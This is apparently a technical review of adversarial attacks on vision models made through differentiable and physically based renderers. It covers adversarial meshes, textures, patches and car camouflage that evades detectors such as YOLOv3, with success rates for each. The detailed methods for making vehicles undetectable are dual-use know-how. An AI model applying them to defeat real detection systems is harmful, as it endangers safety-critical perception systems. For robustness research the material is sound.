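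The errors in that experiment were random, whereas a renderer's errors follow a pattern. Local parameters help only if the error leaves most of their gradients unaffected, as it does for vertices away from an outline. An error that affects every pixel in a similar way, such as a heavy blur, could distort most of the gradients.

### Shape attacks that ignore the outline

The vertex attack by Liu and colleagues, whose gradient leaves out moving outlines, fits this argument. A pixel's colour is the albedo $\rho$ times the shading $F$, so a small movement of the vertices changes it by

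$$dI = F\,d\rho + \rho\,dF$$

They drop the first term because their renderer gives each triangle a single colour, which leaves only the change in shading. They justify leaving out the outlines by saying that changes in visibility can be ignored for infinitesimal perturbations.

In an image with one sample per pixel, a small enough movement carries no outline past a pixel's centre, so only the shading changes. But an attack takes steps of finite size. If the outline moves twice as far, it passes about twice as many pixel centres, and the shading also changes about twice as much. Small steps therefore don't make the outline's effect small compared with the shading's.

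A better justification is that few pixels lie on the outline. A disc with a radius of 50 pixels covers about 7,850 pixels, but its outline is only about 314 pixels long, a ratio of about 25 to 1. A fine mesh also makes shading very sensitive to vertex movement.

Neither point helps much when a plain object rotates as a whole. A turn of 0.01 radians (about 0.6 degrees) changes the shading of a face lit at 45 degrees by only about 0.007. The same turn can move an edge 100 pixels from the axis by a full pixel, which changes the pixels there by the full contrast between object and background. Liu and colleagues list derivatives of visibility among the extensions that could make "adversarial poses" possible.

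The incomplete gradient was good enough for attacks on vertices, which usually took fewer than ten steps, or a few seconds. With the same limit on how far each vertex could move, shapes found with the gradient fooled the classifier more often than randomly perturbed ones, so the shading gradient was useful. *MeshAdv* (2018) used the biased gradients of Neural Mesh Renderer and reached nearly 100% success in attacks on shape.

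But these shapes were fragile. Liu and colleagues optimized a shape or a lighting pattern for some views of an object and tested it on others:

| Views used in the attack | Success of shapes on unseen views | Success of lighting on unseen views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 29.4% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 64.2% |

The lighting had only 147 coefficients, while the mesh had more than 10,000 vertices with three coordinates each. But every lighting coefficient affects the object from every side, whereas a vertex adjusted for one view may be hidden in the next. An exact gradient might produce equally fragile shapes, so this result doesn't show how much the missing boundary term mattered. Still, a high success rate on single images is weak evidence that a gradient is good enough for an attack that has to keep working when the view changes.

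Having few parameters can also make an attack difficult, even when the gradient is exact. Liu and colleagues restricted the lighting to natural skylight, described by the cloudiness of the air and two angles for the sun. Their renderer renders no shadows, so the lighting gradient had no boundary error. They still found adversarial skies, but reported that having only three parameters made the search harder. Pose attacks also have few parameters, which may explain some of their difficulty.

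### Lighting, material and the Blender results

Zeng, Liu and colleagues also tested attacks with exact gradients. In their differentiable renderer, attacks that changed surface normals succeeded far more often than attacks that changed lighting or material. All three attacks used the same images, the same limit on pixel changes and up to 120 steps. None of them moved an outline, so boundary errors can't explain the difference.

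The researchers attribute this to the local effect of each normal. Their lighting was an environment map with a separate brightness for every direction, so it had many parameters. Locality seems to matter here as well as the number of parameters.

They also attacked through Blender with zero-order estimates and had far less success: 14 of 102 images on AlexNet and 6 of 102 on ResNet-34. It would be easy to blame the missing analytic gradient, but almost everything else changed too:

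| | Differentiable renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| What the attack changed | Surface normals, lighting or material | Colour, position, rotation and five lighting values, 14 numbers in all |
| Images attacked | 233 | 102 |
| Maximum steps | 120 | 500 on AlexNet, 200 on ResNet-34 |
| Update | Sign of the analytic gradient | Central differences with the Adam optimizer |
| Limit on visible change | Cut-off at 18 of 255 brightness levels | Penalty added to the loss |
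| Success on AlexNet | 89%, 30% and 19% | 14% |
| Success on ResNet-34 | 88%, 14% and 3% | 6% |

The two attacks share no geometric parameters. Even the gap between AlexNet and ResNet-34 in Blender is hard to interpret, because the attack on ResNet-34 ran for fewer steps.

A comparison within the Blender experiment is more informative. When the attacker could change the rendered image's pixels directly, 99 of the 102 attacks on AlexNet succeeded within the same 500 steps, and all 102 on ResNet-34 succeeded within 200. On the same images, success against AlexNet fell from 97% to 14% when the attacker could change only 14 scene parameters instead of individual pixels. The paper names only a zero-order optimizer for these tests, so the pixel attack presumably used it too. If so, the type of gradient estimate was not the main obstacle to the scene-parameter attack.

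An attack's success rate also depends on how much visible change is allowed. Alcorn and colleagues also used central differences and hit specific target classes 92% of the time, but they let the attacker turn a school bus upside down. Zeng, Liu and colleagues needed only some wrong answer, which is normally much easier, but they penalized any visible difference from the original image. A pose attack's success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the range of poses the attacker could use.

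### Sparse and conflicting texture gradients

Changing a texture moves no edges, so a texture gradient has no boundary error. It can still be a poor guide for an attack that has to work from many distances and angles. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) identified two problems and tested a remedy for each in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*. They optimized a car's paint against the detector YOLOv3, using 20,000 simulated images from different angles and distances.

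Texture gradients become sparser as the camera moves away from the object. From 15 metres, a car covers about a ninth as many pixels as from 5 metres. Suppose each image pixel samples one texture pixel, and the view from 5 metres samples them all. An optimization step from 15 metres then updates only one texture pixel in nine and leaves the ones in between unchanged. Liang and colleagues copy the gradient of each updated texture pixel to its neighbours within a set radius. Increasing the radius improved the attack up to a point, then made it worse because gradients spread to parts of the texture they did not apply to.

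Views can also conflict. One view may call for a darker patch and another for a brighter one, so their gradients cancel. Many similar views can have the opposite effect and dominate the average. Liang and colleagues sort the views by loss, starting with the one where the attack is doing worst. From each gradient $g_i$ they remove the part that points along the gradients already processed:

$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i}\frac{g_i\cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\,g_j^{\perp}$$

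The method then averages the results. For example, suppose the gradient for two texture pixels is (1, 1) in the hardest view and (−1, 0.5) in another. The ordinary average is (0, 0.75), which leaves the first pixel unchanged. The method changes the second gradient to (−0.75, 0.75), so the average becomes (0.125, 0.875). Compared with ordinary averaging at the same learning rate, the loss falls a third faster in the hardest view and about a sixth more slowly in the other. If two views have identical gradients, the second becomes zero.

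The table gives the detectors' average precision on the car, in percent. Lower values mean a stronger attack. The attack used gradients from YOLOv3 but not from Faster R-CNN.

| Texture | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 90.2 | 95.7 |
| Attack with the ordinary gradient | 11.8 | 41.0 |
| With gradients copied to neighbours | 3.5 | 18.3 |
| With conflicts between views removed | 8.6 | 31.6 |
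| With both changes | 2.2 | 14.6 |

This experiment comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of the gradient, since the car, the renderer and the victim stay the same in every attack. Both changes make the gradient less accurate. The ordinary average is the correct derivative for the images in the current step, and the correct derivative is zero for a texture pixel that appears in none of them. But the attacker wants a texture that also works at other distances, where those pixels will be visible. Copying the gradient is a guess about what those other views would require, and the guess worked well in this case.

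The results partly support the idea that local parameters tolerate a poor gradient. On YOLOv3, the detector used for the optimization, the ordinary gradient achieved 89% of the total reduction in average precision. On Faster R-CNN it achieved only 67%, so the flawed gradient weakened the attack much more when the paint was tested on a different detector. The single-step experiment of Ilyas and colleagues could not have shown this difference, because it tested each image only once and on one network.

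### The missing renderer comparison

Measuring how a renderer's gradients affect an attack requires changing the renderer while keeping the scene, victim model and budget fixed. No published study appears to have done this for pose or shape.

*Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) comes close to measuring how gradient errors affect texture attacks. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues optimized paint for the same car with three versions of a renderer based on Neural Mesh Renderer, and measured average precision over six detectors on a scale from 0 to 1. The original version gave 0.201. Adding a network that reproduces the scene's light and weather on the car lowered this to 0.091. These two versions optimize a separate block of colours for each face, which the attacker then has to convert into a flat texture. The third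 version sends the gradient directly to the flat texture and scored 0.082.

To build the third version, Zhou and colleagues had to fix another source of sparse gradients. The renderer fills each face's block of colours by reading from the flat texture, but it never reads many of the texture's pixels, so those pixels get no gradient. In their example, large areas kept their initial random colours. They rewrote the procedure so that every texture pixel contributes to a block, but they give no attack scores without this fix.

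Most of the improvement therefore came from making the image more realistic, not from extending the gradient's reach. The third version's small gain of 0.009 over the second is also uncertain, because the loss changed too. All three attacks penalised abrupt colour changes, but the third applied the penalty to the texture and the others applied it to the rendered image. Removing the penalty from the third version raised its score from 0.082 to 0.160, a far larger change than the 0.009 gain.

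Stricter comparisons may be rare because of practical obstacles. *UNDREAM* notes that differentiable renderers often require specialist knowledge and manual scene set-up, so reproducing one scene in several of them takes work. Even then, the lighting might not match, as Alcorn and colleagues found with only two renderers.

An experiment within a single renderer would avoid this problem. Mitsuba's projective integrators let users set the number of boundary samples to zero, which removes the boundary term from the gradient without changing the image. Researchers could run a pose attack and a vertex attack, each with and without those samples. The interior term in recent versions may already include part of an outline's movement, so the test could understate the effect. But if locality matters as much as the existing results suggest, removing the boundary samples should harm the pose attack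 much more than the vertex attack.

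## Attacks made in a rasterizer and tested in another renderer

When a finished object is tested in a second renderer, it no longer changes, so the gradient plays no part and any loss of success comes from differences between the images. If the attacker used a rasterizer and the second renderer simulates light more fully, that loss reflects both the missing light transport and every other difference between the two programs. The other differences can matter just as much.

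### MeshAdv in its own renderer

*MeshAdv* made adversarial shapes with Neural Mesh Renderer and tested them in Mitsuba. It used 3D models from seven categories, including aeroplanes, bicycles and chairs. Each model had one uniform colour, so a classifier had to recognize it from its shape and shading. For each category, the paper used 72 combinations of camera and lighting under which the victim networks, DenseNet and Inception-v3, always recognized the unaltered objects.

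They then tried to make each image pass for each of the other six categories, which comes to 3,024 attacks per network. Write $\Delta v_i$ for the displacement of vertex $i$ and $N(i)$ for the vertices joined to it. The attack minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{q\in N(i)}\lVert\Delta v_i-\Delta v_q\rVert^2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ falls as the network gives the chosen category a higher probability. The double sum is a smoothness loss, which penalizes neighbouring vertices for moving differently. Two neighbours that both move outward by 1 mm add nothing to this loss, but they increase it if one moves outward and the other inward. The researchers chose $\lambda$ by binary search, with five rounds of 1,000 steps.

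When the altered shapes were rendered in Neural Mesh Renderer, whose approximate gradient guided the search, DenseNet classified them as the chosen category in an average of 100% of attempts and Inception-v3 in 99.8%. Attacks on texture succeeded about as often. People still recognized the altered objects in 99% of 3,820 trials.

The vertices moved most where the surface curved sharply and was close to the camera, for example along edges. The researchers explain that moving a vertex there changes the surface normals a lot, and therefore the shading. So the attack relies heavily on how direct light shades small bumps, and a renderer that includes shadows and reflected light computes this shading differently.

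### The same meshes in Mitsuba

The researchers rendered the finished meshes in Mitsuba with the same camera and lights, then ran the same networks on the images. On average, DenseNet misclassified 59.8% of them and Inception-v3 60.9%. The rate ranged from 32% to 83%, depending on the attack's target category. But the networks rarely predicted that category, so the targeted attack barely transferred.

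The drop from 100% to 60% understates how much the attack weakened in Mitsuba, because the 100% includes only images that the network assigned to the chosen category, while the 60% includes any mistake. The attack may not have caused all of those mistakes. The researchers had picked cameras and lights that gave perfect recognition in Neural Mesh Renderer, and the main paper gives no error rate for unaltered meshes in Mitsuba. If the networks already misclassified 20% of the unaltered images there, the attack would have caused errors in only half of the remaining 80%.

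The results also don't show which kind of light weakened the attacks. A chair shades itself more than a bottle does, so if cast shadows were the main cause, attacks on chairs should have weakened most. Readers can't check this because the paper groups its untargeted results by the category the attack aimed for, not by the object it altered.

### Estimating the camera and lights first

*MeshAdv* also describes a way to make targeted attacks transfer when the attacker doesn't know the second renderer's settings. The attacker has one image from Mitsuba, the object's mesh, and a mask of the pixels that show the object. The procedure has four steps:

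1. Adjust the camera in Neural Mesh Renderer until the object's outline matches the mask.
2. Keep that camera and adjust five directional lamps and an ambient light until the object's colours match the image.
3. Run the attack with these settings, adding small random changes to the camera and lights.
4. Render the altered object in Mitsuba with the original settings.

A rasterizer can sometimes match an image better with lights fitted to that image than with the true lights. Suppose the lamps give a surface point a brightness of 0.5 and light bouncing off a nearby wall adds 0.1. With the true lamps, the rasterizer gives 0.5 because it leaves out the bounced light, but with fitted lights it can reach 0.6 by using a brighter ambient light. This correction can't be right everywhere, because the wall's light fades with distance and the ambient light doesn't.

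With this procedure, an altered aeroplane rendered in Mitsuba was classified as a "hammerhead" shark, and an altered rabbit figure caused an object detector to miss a chair. These are single examples without a success rate. The researchers continued each attack until the network gave the wrong answer with high confidence, which may have contributed to these results as much as the fitted lights did.

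### Moves that change more than the light

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* used a neural renderer, for which it cites Neural Mesh Renderer, to alter the textures of objects around an agent that answers questions about a house. The agent's accuracy fell from 50% to 6% when it started 10 steps from its goal, from 44% to 4% at 30 steps, and from 40% to 3% at 50 steps. The altered scenes also lowered accuracy in the agent's original renderer, but by less. The paper gives those results only in charts.

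That original renderer uses OpenGL, a standard interface for rasterization, so missing light transport probably explains little of the loss. The researchers suggest three other causes: saving the textures as JPEG files discards information, the two renderers' settings differed slightly, and the search may have fitted the first renderer too closely or not closely enough.

In *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments* (2021), Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues optimized the textures of ten objects in PyTorch3D and tested them in the game engine Unity, with 60 views of each. They measured the drop in accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, which accounts for views that the network misclassified before the attack. For Inception-v3, accuracy fell by 93% in PyTorch3D but only 38% in Unity. The results in Unity varied widely between objects, with accuracy falling to zero for one and rising slightly for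 another.

When Meloni and colleagues allowed changes up to ten times as large, the fall in accuracy in Unity grew only from 59% to 64% for the classifier MobileNetV2 and from 31% to 38% for Inception-v3. Unity also gives surfaces realistic gloss, which their PyTorch3D set-up lacked, so this test can't separate the influence of missing light effects from that of other differences between the renderers.

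A test with two second renderers separates the causes a little better. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, optimized 100 objects in nvdiffrast, changing mainly the texture and slightly the shape. They then rendered the objects from random viewpoints in MeshLab and Blender. The table compares the transfers for which the papers give numbers:

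| Attack | Network | Original renderer | Second renderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MeshAdv*, shape | DenseNet | 100%, targeted | Mitsuba: 60%, untargeted |
| *MeshAdv*, shape | Inception-v3 | 99.8%, targeted | Mitsuba: 61%, untargeted |
| Meloni and colleagues, texture, fall in accuracy | MobileNetV2 | 98% | Unity: 63% |
| Meloni and colleagues, texture, fall in accuracy | Inception-v3 | 93% | Unity: 38% |
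| Huang and colleagues, texture and shape, targeted | ResNet-101 | 89% | MeshLab: 61%; Blender: 84% |
| Huang and colleagues, texture and shape, targeted | DenseNet-121 | 97% | MeshLab: 75%; Blender: 89% |

MeshLab, a program for inspecting and repairing meshes, normally displays them by rasterization. Yet moving from nvdiffrast to MeshLab lowered the attack's success rate by 28 percentage points on ResNet-101 and 22 on DenseNet-121. Moving to Blender, which can simulate light much more fully, lowered it by only 5 and 8 points. The main paper doesn't name the Blender engine, and one of Blender's engines is a rasterizer, so the Blender result may not measure the effect of light transport at all. But the MeshLab result suggests that implementation differences alone can remove between a fifth and a third of an attack's success.

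Researchers could isolate the effect of light transport by rendering each object twice in the second renderer, first without shadows and bounced light and then with them. The drop in attack success without them would measure the effect of changing renderers, and any further drop with them would measure the effect of light transport. None of these studies reports such a test.

### How light changes a painted pattern

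Suppose the attacker paints light and dark stripes, with reflectances of 0.5 and 0.1, on the car in the earlier street scene. The street lamp contributes 0.8 and the sky 0.2, so a stripe in full light has a brightness equal to its reflectance.

A network usually receives an encoded image rather than these raw amounts of light. The standard sRGB encoding brightens dark values, storing 0.1 as 0.35 and 0.5 as 0.74. The table shows how a shadow or a highlight changes the stripes. A highlight, which is a mirror-like reflection on glossy paint, adds the same amount of light to both stripes.

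| Lighting | Light stripe | Dark stripe | Difference in light | Difference in the encoded image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full light | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Shadow | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Highlight adding 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Highlight adding 0.7 | 1.00 (cut off from 1.20) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The shadow reduces the difference in light to a fifth, but the encoding restores some of it, so the network still receives about half the original contrast. The weaker highlight doesn't change the difference in light, but it removes almost half the contrast because the encoding compresses bright values. The stronger highlight pushes the light stripe past the brightest value the image can store.

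A shadow also adds an edge that the attacker didn't plan, and this edge is as strong as the adversarial pattern. Where it crosses the light stripe, the brightness drops from 0.50 to 0.10, a change as large as the difference between the two stripes in full light.

Shadows affect small changes of shape even more. The bumps in a *MeshAdv* object are visible because faces at different angles receive different amounts of lamplight. If something blocks the lamp, only the sky lights the object. Skylight comes from all directions, so a slight tilt barely changes how much light a face receives, and the bumps almost disappear while painted stripes remain visible.

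Bounced light can change a pattern's colour as well as its brightness. If a nearby red wall increases the red light reaching the car by 30%, the difference between the stripes grows by 30% in the red channel and stays the same in green and blue. According to Suryanto and colleagues, the neural renderers used in earlier camouflage attacks also lack effects such as shadows between the car and its surroundings, because they draw the two separately. They don't make the windscreen transparent either.

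### Differences that have nothing to do with light transport

Two renderers can compute the same amounts of light and still produce different images. One cause is a difference in tone mapping, the conversion from amounts of light to stored pixel values. A renderer that skips the sRGB encoding stores the stripes as 0.50 and 0.10 instead of 0.74 and 0.35, so the whole image is too dark. *ALLUDE* had this problem with Unreal Engine on Linux servers without a display, and had to force the encoding.

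Texture filtering affects how fine patterns appear. If each stripe is one texture pixel wide and the car is far away, a renderer that averages the texture shows a uniform 0.3. A renderer that reads only the nearest texture pixel returns either 0.5 or 0.1, and this value can change when the car moves slightly. An attack that relies on one of these behaviours may fail in a renderer with the other.

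An experiment by Liu, Wang and colleagues supports the advice to avoid fine patterns. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), they optimized car paint in a differentiable renderer based on soft rasterization and tested it in the driving simulator CARLA. Their loss penalizes abrupt colour changes between neighbouring texture pixels. Removing this penalty reduced success against convolutional detectors from 82% to 68%, which they attribute partly to fine adversarial noise that doesn't survive changes of viewpoint. They don't report success in the original renderer, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of changing renderers.

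File conversion can damage an attack before the second renderer runs. JPEG compression loses information, and materials in one file format may have no exact equivalent in another. Meloni and colleagues had to convert their objects from Unity's format to PyTorch3D's and back, substituting one kind of colour map for another. This approximation works best for neutral light and dull surfaces.

The texture layout can also differ between two copies of the same car. In *ALLUDE*, the simulator's model used the same part of the texture for its left and right sides, while the published adversarial textures had a separate area for each side. The two layouts also had opposite vertical directions. Without corrections for both differences, the pattern on the car would have been scrambled, and the attack would have appeared not to transfer for reasons unrelated to rendering.

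### Why any wrong answer is easier to keep than a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, so it can tolerate larger changes in the scores. Suppose that in the original renderer, a network gives the attacker's chosen class a score of 9, another wrong class 6 and the true class 4. In the second renderer, the chosen class drops to 5 and the other scores stay the same. The other wrong class now has the highest score, so a targeted attack fails but an untargeted one still succeeds. The untargeted attack would fail only if the true class also gained more than 2 points.

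A misclassification that the second renderer causes by itself still counts as an untargeted success. It almost never counts as a targeted success, because the wrong class is unlikely to be the one the attacker chose.

Changing the renderer doesn't always defeat a targeted attack. The targeted attacks of Huang and colleagues survived the change much better than those in *MeshAdv*, but the two attacks differed in several ways. Huang and colleagues relied mainly on texture, which remains visible in shadow. They also averaged over random viewpoints, contrast and blur, while the shapes that *MeshAdv* moved to Mitsuba had to work in only one image.

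Those single-view shapes probably fooled the classifier by only a small margin. In a separate test within Neural Mesh Renderer, *MeshAdv* optimized shapes for 5 to 15 views and tried them on 20 new ones. Targeted success was at most 79%, with 15 training views within a 15-degree range, and only 28% with five training views across a 60-degree range. Moving the camera therefore broke many targeted attacks even in the same renderer.

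### Transfers to newer detectors

Recent tests often change the detector along with the renderer, which makes the renderer's effect harder to measure. Lou and colleagues tested nine camouflages, including their own, on cars in CARLA. One of them, FCA, had been optimized against YOLOv3 with a simple differentiable renderer, but it lowered YOLOv3's average precision only from 0.53 to 0.50. A change of detector can't explain this weak result. The wide range of test conditions, with cameras placed from ground level to directly overhead in six kinds of weather, may have contributed.

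Lou and colleagues optimized their camouflage in their own renderer and tested it in CARLA, where it reduced YOLOv3's average precision to 0.02. The larger models DINO and GLIP still reached 0.74 and 0.67, compared with 0.90 and 0.94 for normal paint. In this case, changing the detector weakened the attack far more than moving it to CARLA did.

*ALLUDE* applied three published camouflages to a car in Unreal Engine 5.7 and tested them on the detector DETR. The researchers also tried a texture of random noise, a comparison that the other transfer tests lack. The table gives average precision:

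| Texture | Clear noon | Light rain | Dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At dusk and at night, random noise hid the car about as well as the adversarial textures did, so those results aren't evidence that an attack transferred. At clear noon, only RAUCA worked. RAUCA uses a network to reproduce different lighting and weather during optimization, which may explain its advantage over FCA, but the two attacks also differ in other ways.

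Liu, Wang and colleagues tried to remove such differences. They took several older attacks, replaced each one's renderer with their own, and optimized the textures again. Their renderer models how a surface reflects both direct light and light from its surroundings. All the older attacks became more successful, which suggests that their original renderers had limited them. But the new renderer also handles edges and texture sampling differently, so more realistic lighting may not explain all of the improvement.

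They also printed their own camouflage and put it on a 1:18 scale model car. Its success rate against convolutional detectors was 73% in photographs and 82% in CARLA. Against transformer-based detectors, it was 71% in photographs and 80% in CARLA.

### Random lighting as a substitute

Simulating light transport is slow, so an attacker may instead vary a rasterizer's simple lights at random and hope that the pattern becomes robust enough for realistic lighting. Photographs of 3D-printed objects, such as Athalye and colleagues' turtle, show that this can work, because real photographs contain every kind of light transport. Huang and colleagues printed 20 objects and filmed them against three backgrounds, and the classifiers predicted the attacker's chosen class in 76% to 92% of frames.

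Random lights can produce only images that the rasterizer can draw. Suppose a shadow covers half of a flat car door, so the lit half receives light of 1.0 and the shaded half 0.2. In a rasterizer with distant lights and no shadows, every point on the door receives the same light. The closest single value is 0.6, which is wrong by 0.4 on both halves. Random lighting can make the whole door bright in one image and dark in the next, but it can't produce a shadow's edge across the pattern. If the rasterizer doesn't model gloss, random lights can't produce highlights either.

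Attackers could imitate some of these effects with little computation by painting random dark or bright patches over the texture during optimization. Liu, Wang and colleagues similarly hide random blocks of the texture to represent objects in front of the car. Leaving out this step lowered success by six to seven percentage points. A hidden block resembles a hard shadow, so the step may also protect the attack against shadows, but they didn't test that separately.

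Lou and colleagues object to random lighting for a different reason. Minimizing the average loss can leave a few combinations of view and light in which the attack always fails. Their method keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each combination and selects that combination with probability proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. They set $\tau$ to 1, so a combination that scores 2 points higher than another comes up about seven times as often. This directs more of the search towards difficult conditions, but only those the renderer can reproduce.

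## Attacks optimized with realistic light

An attacker who wants realistic shadows and reflections during optimization can compute both the image and the gradient in a path tracer, which is slow, or take the realistic image from one program and the gradient from another.

### A stop sign in redner

One of Li's demonstrations of redner was an attack. The scene contained a stop sign that VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, recognized as a street sign. Li used gradient descent to lower the combined score of the classes "street sign" and "traffic light", changing 2,256 numbers at once: the camera pose, the light's intensity, the sun's position, and the sign's position, rotation, and vertex displacements. Most of these numbers must be vertex displacements, since the other quantities need only a few each.

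After five steps, the classifier's most probable class was "handrail". After 23 steps, both original classes had dropped out of the top five, and their combined probability was below 5%.

Li's attack used a single scene and changed the camera, light and shape together, so we can't tell which change fooled the classifier. Moving the camera might have been enough, since Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 recognized the median object in only 3% of random poses. Li didn't repeat the attack with a rasterizer or without the edge samples. Li also doesn't present it as a robust way to attack networks, because computer-generated scenes differ statistically from photographs.

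Li used 256 samples per pixel here, compared with four when recovering scene parameters from images. Li does not explain the increase in the thesis, but more samples would reduce the bias that noise causes in the gradient of a network's loss.

### Textures and patches in Mitsuba

*REVAMP* (Hull, Wang and Chau, 2023) presents a Python library for creating adversarial textures in Mitsuba scenes. The user picks a scene, an object, a target class and a number of camera positions. The library renders the scene, passes the image to an object detector, and changes the texture step by step until the detector reports the target class. The example attacks aim to have a mailbox detected as a stop sign, a rock formation as a bus, and an underwater cube as an aeroplane. The water distorts the light around the cube, an effect that ordinary rasterizers leave out.

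The paper shows these examples but gives no success rates. In its illustrative walk-through, the mailbox needed a large change before the detector reported a stop sign, and the confidence was still low.

*Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems* (Nder and Hedna, 2025) reports numbers for a later patch attack in Mitsuba 3, against a classifier that judges whether a lorry trailer is empty, half full or full. Nder and Hedna generated 5,910 trailer scenes with different cargo, lighting and camera positions. At each step, their program chose a scene, cast rays from the camera to find visible surfaces, placed the patch on one of them, rendered the scene and updated the patch.

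For comparison, other patches were optimized by pasting them into a finished render with the correct perspective. This takes less compute but leaves out bounced light, shadows on the patch and objects in front of it.

| Goal | Patch pasted into the image | Patch rendered in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Make an empty trailer look full | 26.5% | 84.9% |
| Make a full trailer look empty | 10.1% | 30.3% |

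Rendering the patch in the scene roughly tripled the success rate for both goals, but the pasted patches lacked occlusion as well as realistic light, so the gain can't be attributed to light alone. If the researchers tested both kinds in fully rendered scenes, as their description suggests, the pasted patches also had to work in a renderer they weren't optimized with. A rasterizer with correct occlusion but no shadows would have been a more informative comparison. Nder and Hedna did not print any patches.

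### What 1,000 steps cost

Suppose an attack takes 1,000 steps, averages over eight views per step, and needs 10 seconds to render and differentiate each view. That is 8,000 views and 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. None of the Mitsuba attacks described here reports a time per view, so the table compares this assumed time with measured times for redner and nvdiffrast:

| Renderer and setting | Time per view | Time for 8,000 views |
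|---|---|---|
| Path tracer, assumed time | 10 s | 22 hours |
| redner, 256 by 256 pixels, 4 samples per pixel | about 0.3 s | 40 minutes |
| redner, 256 samples per pixel | about 75 s | 7 days |
| nvdiffrast, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 0.0026 s | 21 seconds |

The 75 seconds is an estimate based on Li's time of about five minutes for a gradient image with 1,024 samples per pixel, since a quarter of the samples should take about a quarter of the time. The timings in the table come from different scenes, image sizes and graphics cards, and they leave out the victim network's computation. Still, the number of samples per pixel clearly matters as much as the choice of path tracer.

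Taking fewer, larger steps can save time. A standard attack in *ALLUDE* updates the texture 40 times, using 10 frames for each update. At 10 seconds each, those 400 frames would take 67 minutes. Each update can change a texture value by up to 6% of its full range, so the search is coarse.

Vehicle camouflage usually needs many more views. *RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu et al., 2024) optimized one texture with five passes through 40,960 images. At 10 seconds per view, this would take almost 24 days, so an attack on this scale needs a faster source of gradients.

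### A car drawn by two renderers

PAV-Camou, the attack in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, draws the painted parts of a car in PyTorch3D and takes everything else from CARLA. With a mask $P$ that is 1 on the painted parts and 0 elsewhere, the combined image is

$$I = P\,I_{\text{PyTorch3D}} + (1-P)\,I_{\text{CARLA}}$$

The researchers make the mask by giving the car a texture with only two shades of grey, rendering it without directional or point lights, and separating the shades at a brightness between them. Strong light would make this separation unreliable because a highlight can make the darker shade as bright as the lighter one.

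Only the PyTorch3D part depends on the adversarial texture, so the gradient comes entirely from PyTorch3D. The researchers rendered all 6,336 CARLA training images in advance, and these stay fixed. They call CARLA a physically based renderer, but it runs on Unreal Engine, a real-time game engine that approximates light transport instead of tracing full light paths for every pixel.

The researchers printed their textures, attached them to a 1:20 model car on a turntable, and filmed it. They had optimized the textures against Faster R-CNN, so YOLOv3 tests whether the attack carries over to another detector. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector found the car:

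| Texture on the model car | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 81.8 | 62.5 |
| Random pattern | 81.8 | 44.3 |
| Optimized with PyTorch3D alone | 50.0 | 78.4 |
| Optimized with both renderers, without the layout correction | 45.5 | 79.5 |
| Optimized with both renderers and the layout correction | 9.1 | 1.1 |

The layout correction reduces how much the flat texture stretches when it wraps around the car. The PyTorch3D-only texture included this correction, so the drops from 50.0% to 9.1% and from 78.4% to 1.1% measure the effect of adding CARLA.

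Better light on the adversarial pattern can't explain these large drops, because PyTorch3D lights the pattern in the same simplified way whether or not CARLA supplies the rest of the image. CARLA adds realistic streets, windows, wheels and unpainted bodywork around the pattern. The researchers similarly argue that combining the two renderers reduces the influence of the unpainted parts on the texture.

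The YOLOv3 results are also strange. When either improvement was missing, YOLOv3 detected the car more often than it did with the original paint, but with both improvements it almost never detected the car. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/88, so the researchers probably scored only 88 frames per texture. They don't report repeating the optimization, so some of the difference between textures could be due to chance.

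### Gradients from a second copy of the scene

UNDREAM applies the adversarial texture inside the realistic simulator and uses a differentiable renderer only for the gradient. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Unreal Engine renders the scene with the current texture.
2. The victim network processes these images, and the program computes the loss and its gradient for each pixel.
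3. Mitsuba, which holds a copy of the object and camera for every frame, carries this gradient back to the texture.
4. The program updates the texture and loads it into Unreal Engine for the next round.

With $T$ for the texture, the gradient is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dI}\bigg|_{I_{\text{Unreal}}}\cdot\;\frac{dI_{\text{Mitsuba}}}{dT}$$

The two factors come from different images, so their product isn't the exact gradient for either renderer. It is a good approximation if the images line up pixel by pixel and the scenes have similar light. To align them, the program has to convert between two coordinate systems with different vertical axes, handedness, units and rotation conventions. If the images are a few pixels apart, the gradient for a fine pattern goes to the wrong texture pixels.

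A difference in lighting between the two renderers does less harm in a single view. In either renderer, brightening a texture pixel normally brightens the image pixels that show it. The lighting difference therefore changes the size of each contribution to the gradient but not its sign, and an attack that uses only signs ignores the size.

With several views, the summed gradient can have the wrong sign. Suppose a texture pixel is fully lit in one view and in shadow in another, where it receives a fifth of the light. The network's gradient is +1 in the first view and −3 in the second. The true total is 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.4, so the attacker should darken the texture pixel. If the Mitsuba copy lacks the object that casts the shadow, the total is 1 − 3 = −2, and the attacker brightens it instead.

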